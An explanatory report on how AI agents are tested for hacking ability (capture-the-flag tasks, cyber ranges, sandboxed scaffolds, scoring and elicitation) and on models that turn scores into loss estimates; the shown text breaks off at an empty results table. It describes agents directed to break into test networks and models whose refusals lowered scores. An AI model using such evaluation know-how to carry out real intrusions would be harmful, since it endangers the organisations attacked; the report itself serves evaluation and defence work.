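# Cyber capability tests for AI models and what they say about real-world intrusion risk

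## What intrusion involves and how a model is tested for it

Cyber capability tests measure how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. AI developers test their own models, and government institutes also test them, often before release. Academics and security companies build more tests. The tests usually involve a language model agent, which is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that runs commands and uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Testers build a target, direct the agent to attack it and record how far it gets. Companies and governments then treat the results as a warning about attacks on real organisations. The reliability of that warning is harder to judge than the scores suggest, and judging it requires some knowledge of what a break-in involves and what happens in a test.

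### The stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces vulnerabilities to flaws, features and user error. A flaw is a mistake in the design or code. A feature is a vulnerability if attackers can misuse it, even when it works as intended. User error includes choosing a guessable password or, for an administrator, never installing a fix. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

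A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the maker when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists yet. Zero-days fetch high prices for that reason, but the advantage is temporary. The NCSC warns that once a zero-day attack becomes public, other attackers build reusable versions, sometimes within days. Even skilled attackers often try off-the-shelf tools first, because so many systems lack basic protections. Testing whether an agent can discover a new flaw therefore measures a different ability from testing whether it can use a published one, and an organisation has reason to worry about both.

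A credential, such as a username and password or a digital key, is proof that someone is allowed to log in to a machine. An attacker with a stolen credential may not need an exploit.

Security organisations divide an intrusion into stages. NCSC uses four, and MITRE, a US non-profit whose ATT&CK catalogue supplies much of the field's vocabulary, uses more, but the outline is the same. The attacker first gathers information about the target organisation's software, internet-facing machines and staff, then gains access to one machine or account. That access may carry few rights, so the attacker tries to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator, who can change almost anything on a machine. The attacker then moves between machines ("lateral movement" in MITRE's terms), often using credentials collected along the way. Finally, the attacker carries out the objective, which might be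 copying data, altering payments or shutting a system down.

Real intrusions are less orderly than a fixed sequence of stages. Attackers probe, fail at one stage and repeat earlier ones. Careful attackers also try to avoid triggering the organisation's monitoring throughout, but many tests leave out the need to avoid detection.

### One test run from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, has published an unusually full account of what happens during a test run. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports tests of nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string called the flag.

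The run began with a 144-word system message. It told the model to work without user input, that a program connected it to a Linux machine, and which tools it had. It also told the model to be rigorous, creative and tenacious. The task prompt that followed could be very short. UK AISI keeps its real prompts private but released invented ones in the same style. Two of these do not identify the weakness. One consists of a single riddle-like sentence and the format of the flag. The other names a remote machine that the agent cannot log in to, states that a service there accepts connections, and points to a copy of the service's source code.

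The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The model itself runs outside it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the institute's testing software, Inspect, also sits outside the sandbox, where it receives the model's requests and sends the corresponding commands in. Testers decide separately which tools the model gets, how strongly to isolate the host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. In the transcript study, for instance, the agent could visit websites on an approved list but not the open internet.

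The model then works in a loop run by software called the scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a message, which may contain reasoning, commentary and a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes the next message. If a message contains no tool request, the scaffold inserts a line urging the model to proceed on its best judgement. This scaffold offered five tools: a Python interpreter, a command line, two programs for inspecting compiled software, and a tool for submitting a flag. Most runs took between 100 and 800 messages.

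Here a run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, when the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once, or when the agent had used 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The limit on tokens per attempt is called the token budget, and it is a measure of the computing effort allowed. Testers set budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, put the average cost at around $10 per run under a limit of 50 million tokens, and no run reached $60. The total cost is higher because a usable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. The budget also affects the result, since some tasks are solved only late in a long run, so a score published without its budget is hard to interpret.

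Success is easy to check because a program only has to compare the submitted string with the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, UK AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) called this a main attraction of the format. He said the drawback is that an agent that came within one step of the flag scores the same zero as one that got nowhere. For longer tasks, testers add checkpoints or read the log of the run to see how far the agent got.

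A single attempt at a task is weak evidence of a language model's ability, because its output varies from run to run. Some variation remains even with the model's randomness setting at zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. UK AISI therefore gave each model ten attempts at each task, for a total of 6,390 runs.

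Two common ways of scoring such attempts can give very different results. If an agent solves a task on three of ten attempts, its average success rate is 30%, but it gets full credit under "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a 10% chance per attempt thus has about a 65% chance of getting credit under pass@10. Pass@10 better reflects an attacker who can retry freely, while the average better reflects one who gets a single try before someone notices. With only ten attempts at a single task, an observed rate of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so testers rely on averages over dozens of tasks.

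A model can fail a run even if it has the skill to succeed. Developers fit their released models with safeguards to limit harmful use, including refusal training, filters and account checks. UK AISI found from its transcripts that one model had refused in at least 30% of its runs, mostly by typing an apology into the tool for submitting flags. The automatic check correctly scored those runs as failures, but the institute concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had never attempted. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

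Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability by adjusting its scaffold, prompts, tools and budget. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting a model to break a problem into parts, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The argument for elicitation is that a capable attacker would do it too, and the institute cites research that equates the gains to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. Testers can also take elicitation too far by tuning a scaffold on the same tasks they use for the reported score. As a starting point, the international guidance suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and holding back most of the rest for the final score.

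### From chat questions to networks

In 2023, testers mostly tested models by asking them questions. An expert might pose as an unskilled criminal, ask how to do something harmful, and press for detail where the answers looked worrying. Testers also used sets of graded questions to make similar checks at scale. Starting with questions was sensible because they cover many topics quickly. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from early 2024, described automated tests as potentially "broad but shallow", useful for deciding where to look more closely.

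Testers moved on from questions about hacking to capture-the-flag tasks because capturing a flag requires an agent to carry out a hack, not just describe one. The tasks can also be graded automatically, which helped because UK AISI, as Ghanem explained, often had only a short time with a model before its release. Public hacking competitions supplied ready-made puzzles and records of how long human players took to solve them. But solutions were widely available online, where a model might have seen them in training, so UK AISI also commissioned private tasks.

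Puzzles are also limited because someone designed them to be solved. Testers turned to real software because it is larger and messier, and because its flaws are the ones attackers use. Early versions of these tests used flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, so testers had a known answer to grade against. By the summer of 2026, even these tests had begun to look dated. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described a general shift towards realistic environments, and quoted Stanford's AI Index on tests that were meant to last for years but became saturated in months, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to separate them.

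A real intrusion involves many steps across many machines, so a test on a single puzzle or program cannot show whether an agent can complete the whole sequence. Testers therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. "The Last Ones", a range built by UK AISI, imitates a company network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has around 20 machines in four sections, and an agent that starts with no credentials must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

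Ranges are laborious to build because they need several operating systems, internal barriers between machines, and consistent clues, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Ghanem suspected that good ones were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real systems, which he thought was probably the right priority. The two lines of work have since started to merge. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, combines real flaws in web software with company-like internal networks behind that software.

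Evaluators still use the older formats. In July 2026, UK AISI compared open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) with closed ones on 70 narrow tasks, allowing five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Short tasks are cheap to run, and a fixed set lets evaluators compare models released months apart.

### Capability and risk

All of these tests measure capability, or what an agent can do under stated conditions, so the conditions are part of the finding. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model, made by the US company Anthropic, was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. The testers gave the agent that access and told it to attack. Their ranges had no active defender,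 meaning a person or system that watches a network and responds to attacks as they happen, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would have raised an alarm. UK AISI said it could not be sure how the model would fare against a well-defended system. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a nearly identical sentence, with the same conditions, from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That assessment was a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

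A tight budget or a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. A test with harder targets can reveal a limit that an easier test would miss. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but it did not succeed against the fully hardened ones.

Risk depends on more than capability. NCSC defines it as the potential for a threat to exploit a vulnerability with some harmful result, and adds that an attacker needs a motive and an opportunity as well as the ability. A capability test supplies the ability and the opportunity by design, and the instruction to attack stands in for the motive. Outside the test, risk depends on who uses the agent, how often, against whom and with what loss. An agent that gets into one in ten weakly protected networks would be close to useless to a criminal set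 on robbing one particular bank, because a bank is not weakly protected and nine noisy failures would attract attention. The same agent, with the same test score, would be very useful to a criminal who does not care which of ten thousand small firms pays a ransom.

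## From a test score to a risk estimate

Estimating harm from a test score takes four inferences: from the score to what the agent can do, from that capability to success against a computer or network in real use, from the success rate to the number of attacks, and from attacks to losses. A capability test mostly provides evidence for the first, and there is much less data about the other three.

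### The chain of inference

For one kind of attack on one kind of target, the expected loss in a year is a product of four quantities:

*L* = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the expected yearly loss from one kind of attack on one kind of target as *L* = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*. *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average loss when one does. Adding up *L* over every kind of attack and target would give the total.

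*P* is a product too, because an intrusion has several stages and an attacker normally has to get through all of them:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at all earlier stages. Small failure rates compound, so an agent with a 90% chance at each of nine stages has only a 39% chance of getting through all nine.

A score supports a claim about a model's capability only if the tasks fairly sample the skill in question and the score was not distorted by refusals, weak elicitation or memorized solutions.

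Capability in tests predicts success on a live system only if real targets resemble the test ones. Unlike a puzzle or a cyber range, a real network may have no way in that the agent can find, or may have an easier one than a test builder would think to include. It may also have active defenders.

The success rate then has to change what attackers do. An attacker who is after money has a reason to try when *P* × *G* > *c*, where *P* is the success rate, *G* is the gain from a success, and *c* is the cost of an attempt. If a success brings in $5,000 and happens 2% of the time, an attempt is worth $100 on average, so the attacker would lose money at $150 per attempt and make money at $15. An agent can therefore increase the number of attacks by being cheaper than a person, even if it is no better at them. The attacker still has to get access to a suitable model, maintain the servers and accounts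 that an attack needs, and avoid arrest.

The losses from attacks depend on who the victims are. A firm with good offline backups may lose a day's work, while one without them may pay a ransom, and this difference has little to do with the agent's skill.

Because *P* is the product of the *p* values for each stage, it cannot be larger than the smallest *p*. If an agent in a well-run test always fails at a stage that the attack needs, that limits what it could do alone. A perfect score at one stage sets no minimum for *P*, because the agent could still fail at another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a template for a "cyber inability argument", which uses the upper limit and breaks the claim that a model is safe into scenarios with particular attackers, methods and targets. The limit no longer applies if a human accomplice or a better model can complete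 the stage that the agent fails at.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year by hand and 2% succeed, which gives 20 intrusions. If an AI agent makes attempts cheaper, and criminals now make 10,000 with a 3% success rate, the result is 300 intrusions. That is fifteen times as many, though the success rate rose only by half. A test that compared success rates would miss the tenfold increase in attempts, which accounts for most of the change.

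Now suppose that testers had measured the agent only on weakly defended networks, where it succeeded 30% of the time. Applying that rate to all 10,000 attempts would predict 3,000 intrusions. If only one attempt in ten falls on a weakly defended network, and the agent never gets into the others, the overall rate is 0.1 × 30% = 3%, and the prediction drops to 300. In general,

*P* = *w* × *s*(weak) + (1 − *w*) × *s*(strong)

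where *w* is the share of attempts that fall on weakly defended targets and each *s* is the success rate on that kind of target. It is easy to use the wrong share for *w*. The share of weakly defended organisations in the economy is only a starting point, because attackers choose their targets. If they can pick out weak networks well enough to aim half their attempts at them, the same agent with the same score produces 1,500 intrusions.

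The zero for well-defended networks was also an assumption, since the test never measured it. Setting it to 1%, going back to one attempt in ten on weak targets, and adding a loss for each intrusion gives this:

| Target | Attempts | Success rate | Intrusions | Loss per intrusion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million |
| Well defended | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | $500,000 | $45 million |

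Well-defended targets now account for under a quarter of the intrusions but almost nine-tenths of the loss. That result depends on a 1% success rate against those targets, which nobody measured. If the rate were 0.1%, the total loss would fall from $51 million to $10.5 million. Doubling the success rate on weak targets, the only number the test supplied, would add just $6 million. The example also assumes that rich targets defend themselves well, which seems reasonable for banks but not for many hospitals.

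### The 2025 critique

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers too often treat a solved task as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment in other fields has three parts: identifying a concrete way things could go wrong (hazard identification), estimating how often it will happen (frequency analysis), and estimating how bad it will be (consequence analysis). Choosing a test task identifies a hazard, and running the test provides part of the frequency analysis, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. The rest of the frequency analysis is estimating how likely attackers are to adopt the tool, which depends on whether it cuts costs, reaches more victims at once, needs less expertise, and gets past existing defences at least as well as older methods. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether it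 makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who could not before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick the recipient. Studies had shown that language models write good phishing emails, and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a slow rise and then, in March 2023, a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. They infer that writing the email was probably never what limited attackers. They also cite Cormac Herley's older argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, tests of how convincing an AI-written email is may measure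 the wrong thing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tested their framework on an example. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical chores that an attacker might have, worded without obvious malice, and put them to three leading models of 2024. The models complied at least 90% of the time and answered between 33% and 55% of the requests correctly. Despite these figures, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because this kind of help speeds up people who already know what they are doing but does not let them attack many more victims or enable a complete beginner to carry out a whole attack.

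The logical point is right, and the worked example above shows how the same score can be compatible with very different losses. The historical evidence is weaker. Counts of phishing attacks would miss any change in how often the messages work or how much the victims lose, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that adoption might just be slow. Their other precedent is a decade of research on images altered to fool image-recognition systems, which produced thousands of papers and, they say, no documented case of criminals using its more sophisticated methods to cause harm. But that is only one field, and attackers in it had simpler methods available, such as wearing a mask. The verdict of "moderate" also comes from weighing several factors by judgement rather than with numbers, and another assessor could weigh them differently.

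A more serious difficulty is that adoption depends on capability. An agent that finishes the job alone saves nearly all the labour, far more than one that an expert must correct every few minutes. Better scores can therefore go with a larger *N* and *A* as well as a larger *P*. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a finding by the research organisation METR that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do, and they warn that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would change their assessment. Their conclusion about chat assistants in 2024 should not be applied to the agents of late 2026.

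### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

If cost drives adoption, a test should focus on the expensive stages of an attack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They added public records of incidents and the views of outside experts, then chose seven typical attack patterns, including phishing, malware, denial of service (making a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic) and zero-day attacks. They favoured patterns that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The researchers compare the collection to the basket of goods economists use to track inflation, and like that basket, it needs regular updating.

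For each pattern, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that hold up human attackers. A stage can be a bottleneck because it takes a long time, needs a lot of labour or rare expertise, or is hard to repeat across many targets. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, so a model that did it in an afternoon would lower the cost of an attack far more than one that sped up a stage taking minutes.

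The researchers then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks, and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. The model could run up to 30 commands per attempt. It solved both trivial challenges, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, a list of successes in the same paper includes one task labelled hard. Across 1,270 attempts, the model succeeded 16% of the time. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one.

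That model was weak by present standards, and its results varied widely by skill. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information, and 6% on exploiting flaws. Most other tests concentrated on exploiting flaws, this model's weakest skill, and covered less of avoiding detection, its strongest.

The framework improves on choosing tasks that are easy to grade, because it starts from what attackers have tried and gives a reason to test one stage rather than another. But its records cover only attackers who tried to use AI and whom Google could observe, so they presumably miss most of those who run open-weight models on their own machines. Rodriguez and colleagues also propose measuring how much time and expertise a model saves compared with a person, and combining the savings into a "cost differential score", but for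 Gemini they report only solve rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall. A solve rate alone does not give *c*, the cost of an attempt, because it leaves out what the run cost and what a human would have charged.

### Models that turn scores into losses

SaferAI has gone furthest in quantifying the whole chain, starting with a single stage. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group trying to develop and deploy malware against a large company. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. The researchers showed them five tasks from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each one, the experts estimated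 the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly every task in the set. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

The experts all saw the same evidence about the model but worked in two groups, and their disagreement was more informative than the averages. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For a task that took the fastest team about four hours, the first group's estimates ranged from 55% to 60%, and both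 estimates in the second group were 33%. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and conclude that building more puzzles will not close it. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how people do with and without a model's help.

The full models followed in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure meant to produce claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied it to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario, they estimated *N*, *A*, *D* and the stage probabilities in a world without useful AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given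 score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Every estimate came with a range, and a computer simulation drew repeatedly from the ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks, the networks of linked probabilities that the SaferAI models use.

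One baseline risk estimate, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, assumes 10 criminal groups of about ten people each, 200 attempts per group per year, and a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically. A successful attack costs the victim $165,000 in ransom on average, including the 70% of victims who pay no ransom, and $650,000 in recovery. Multiplying these central values gives 128 successful attacks and about $104 million in losses a year.

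The 6.4% overall success rate is the product of nine stage probabilities, the lowest of which are 50% for getting malicious code to run and 60% for gaining initial access. On those figures, an agent that made initial access certain, with the other stages unchanged, would raise the overall rate to 10.7%, which is the most that better skill at breaking in could achieve through *P* alone. Making the first three uncertain stages certain (initial access, running code and gaining privileges) would raise it to about 30%.

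The estimates of volume are much less certain. The figure of 10 groups comes from multiplying about 700 criminal affiliates by a series of rough shares, several of them from security companies' surveys. The range is 1 to 40 groups, with 75 to 500 attempts per group. If both estimates were wrong in the same direction, the yearly number of attempted attacks could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000, and no capability test would narrow that range. The estimates also depend on one another. Part of the evidence for 200 attempts is the number of known successes divided by an assumed success rate of about 10%, so an error in *P* would carry over into *A*. Another part is a calculation of how many attempts a group's staff have time to make, which is about three a week for a group of ten. An agent that did the hands-on work would raise that limit even if it succeeded no more often than the people it replaced.

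In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without it, and a model that solved everything in both benchmarks would raise losses further. None of the four factors was the main driver across the scenarios. The expected loss fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. SaferAI approached 43 people and nine agreed, and the work takes weeks. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five invented experts, and one human checked the output for implausible values. These simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. In the one scenario that both groups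 estimated, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten.

Even the first step, inferring capability from a score, needed a workaround. The risk models require a single "hardest task solved", but real agents do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a list of 47 tasks that SaferAI ordered from easiest to hardest with AI help. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. They then added the ranks from 1 upward and stopped at 14, because including 15 would have taken the total past 113. In the risk model, the agent can therefore solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In fact, it had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones.

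The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond to it, which probably pushes the estimates up. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge these problems and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They argue that publishing specific numbers helps experts see where they disagree, and the pilot supports this. The argument also seems to have appealed to the critics, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda both took part in the pilot and Swanda co-authored the nine-scenario report. For now, the models are more useful for identifying which unknowns matter than for estimating how much money is at stake.

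### Tests as early warnings

One reply is that capability tests were never meant to be risk estimates. Lukošiūtė and Swanda present a version of this argument themselves. Nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, and a change in technology or circumstances can suddenly make an unattractive method practical, so it makes sense to test widely and treat rising scores as an early warning. They answer that their framework is surely incomplete, but that researchers cannot test and defend against everything and need some way to decide what matters most.

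The reply is a good defence of much of what testers do. A smoke alarm has to go off before a fire spreads, without so many false alarms that people take out the battery, but it doesn't have to estimate the damage. Similarly, a test's scores need to rise with the danger, early enough for someone to act. This is a much weaker requirement than knowing *N*, *A* and *D*, but a test can still fail it. Scores on a saturated test can't rise any further when the danger does, and a test of a skill that was never the bottleneck gives false alarms.

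The reply does not justify presenting solved tasks as a measure of risk, the practice Lukošiūtė and Swanda objected to. It is also weaker when a score triggers action, as it does where AI companies promise stronger safeguards at a set level of capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that without a risk estimate, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. Defenders have the same problem. A warning is enough for a hospital to decide to install security fixes faster, but to decide whether a second set of backups is worth the money, it needs at least a rough idea of how often attacks will come and what they will cost.

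## Capture-the-flag tasks and task length in human time

Cybench, the set of puzzles that SaferAI used in its loss estimates, reached saturation in 2026, two years after its release. Testers have since written harder puzzles and found more detailed ways to score the old ones. They also convert scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The often-repeated claim that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every few months is based on time horizons. The evidence for rapid doubling is good for puzzles, but the length of the horizon depends heavily on how testers measure it.

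### Where the tasks come from and how testers grade them

InterCode-CTF, a public task set from late 2023, collects introductory puzzles from picoCTF, an online platform for school pupils and other students. NYU CTF Bench takes its puzzles from the qualifying rounds and finals of CSAW, a competition aimed at university students. Peters (2025), a software engineer who used both sets in a study posted on the forum LessWrong, considered many of the NYU tasks difficult even for experts. The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB), which *CyberCertBench* (2026) cites alongside NYU CTF Bench, was another early attempt to measure agents' offensive abilities.

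The 40 tasks in *Cybench* (2024) come from four competitions for serious players. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the builders wanted tasks that were recent, meaningful and widely spread in difficulty. Each task has subtasks that testers can use to guide an agent towards the flag, but the scores people usually quote are for unguided attempts.

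Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long it took the first team in the original competition to submit the correct flag. The hardest task in the set took about 25 hours. This is better evidence of difficulty than the task writer's opinion because it comes from skilled people who were trying to win. However, first-solve time can understate the work involved if several team members worked on the task at once, or overstate it if the team spent the first half of the competition on other tasks. It also reflects the fastest of many teams, so the typical expert would need longer.

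Peters hoped to find similar records for the other sets, but most of the old competition pages were missing or inaccessible. Peters instead estimated the times with the help of a language model, using Cybench tasks as reference points. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.

### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a rise in Cybench scores from 10% for models from early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and much of the rise came in the second half of 2025. The scores are not fully comparable, since some come from developers' own reports on subsets of the tasks, and the maintainers lowered some older scores because the models had probably seen solutions in training. However, no plausible correction would remove a rise this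 large.

By June 2026, Epoch AI had judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, then ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks and got a success rate of 94.1%. The model refused in seven of the 117 attempts, enough to account for nearly all the failures. If GPT-5.5 solved nearly everything it was willing to try, a more capable model could hardly score higher, so Cybench cannot measure how much more capable it is.

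Epoch AI points out that faulty tasks can also put a test's highest achievable score below 100%. Peters found some tasks in existing sets that nobody could have solved as supplied. The last few percentage points may therefore reflect the quality of the test more than the skill of the model.

In mid-2026, agents still struggled with some kinds of puzzle in live competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists new mathematical cryptography, custom-built program logic and race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations. The same categories are among the hardest in published benchmarks, which suggests that there was a real limit to what agents could do at the time, although that limit has probably moved since.

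Scores also rose on private tasks whose solutions were never public, which suggests that models had not merely memorised public solutions. Irregular keeps one such set, called Atomic Tasks, each of which tests a basic skill. Models scored near zero on the hard ones until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular averaged the scores of whichever leading models were available at each date, and the scaffolds also changed, so the figures do not isolate improvement in the models.

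Scores also jumped on a set of tasks that OpenAI adapted from the hardest tier of NYU CTF Bench. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The 76% is not directly comparable to a Cybench score, because OpenAI reports pass@12, while the usual Cybench score is an average success rate.

### Partial credit and the cost of a solution

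Researchers can learn more from a puzzle by scoring how far the agent got. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used published solutions to break ten challenges into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a credential or gaining administrator rights. They first compared language models' judgements with those of human raters, then used language models to condense the log of each run and judge which checkpoints the agent had passed.

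The best of ten models passed 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent had completed any of the ten challenges, although the researchers had picked them for low to moderate difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of Cybench, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues probably didn't test the strongest models, because they controlled costs by excluding any priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. They also used complete virtual machines as targets and their own scaffold. Their conclusion that current agents "remain limited" applies to mid-priced models in that setup.

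Partial credit gives every checkpoint equal weight, so an agent that always passed the first three of eight and never got further would score 38% without completing an attack. Whether models get stuck at the third step or the seventh matters a great deal for tracking progress, but not for estimating this year's losses, because the attack fails either way. The method also suits the ten chosen challenges better than many real targets, because each of the ten has a single path to the end. Where a target has several paths, checkpoints based on one published solution could penalise an agent that found another.

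A success rate also leaves out cost. Kassianik and colleagues stopped each attempt when the model had spent $2.10, then calculated what the results would have been with a lower limit, counting a task as solved only if the agent found the flag within that limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the Cybench tasks with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with $2.10. The higher limit added about four solved tasks, each of which cost more than four times as much as the average task solved under the lower limit.

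GPT-5.5 solved more, at $1.16 per solved task, while DeepSeek v4 Flash under the lower limit cost $1.03 per solved task. These prices appear to cover all three attempts at each task, because some models' total bills are larger than one attempt per task could have produced. If so, a single success costs less. The prices are useful evidence about *c*, the attacker's cost per attempt, but they cover only the model's tokens and leave out servers, accounts and human labour. Those extras could still add a lot to a bill of around a dollar before a human expert became cheaper.

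Safeguards greatly lowered some of the scores. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what the released product will do. The 11 attempts Sol didn't refuse are better evidence of what it could do if its safeguards failed.

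### The UK AISI suite

UK AISI's suite has stayed useful for longer than Cybench, mainly because it has a harder top tier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite has 95 tasks in four tiers. UK AISI calls the tiers technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to The Decoder, it built the advanced tasks with the security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. These tasks include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), exploiting memory flaws, breaking weak cryptography and unpacking disguised malware.

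Recent models get five attempts at each task, and the score is their average success rate. The budget is 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two lower tiers and 50 million in the two higher ones. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. By February 2026, every leading model had solved the basic tasks, and in the spring GPT-5.5 reached 99% on the practitioner tier. That left only the expert tier to separate the best models:

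| Model | Average success on expert tasks |
|---|---|
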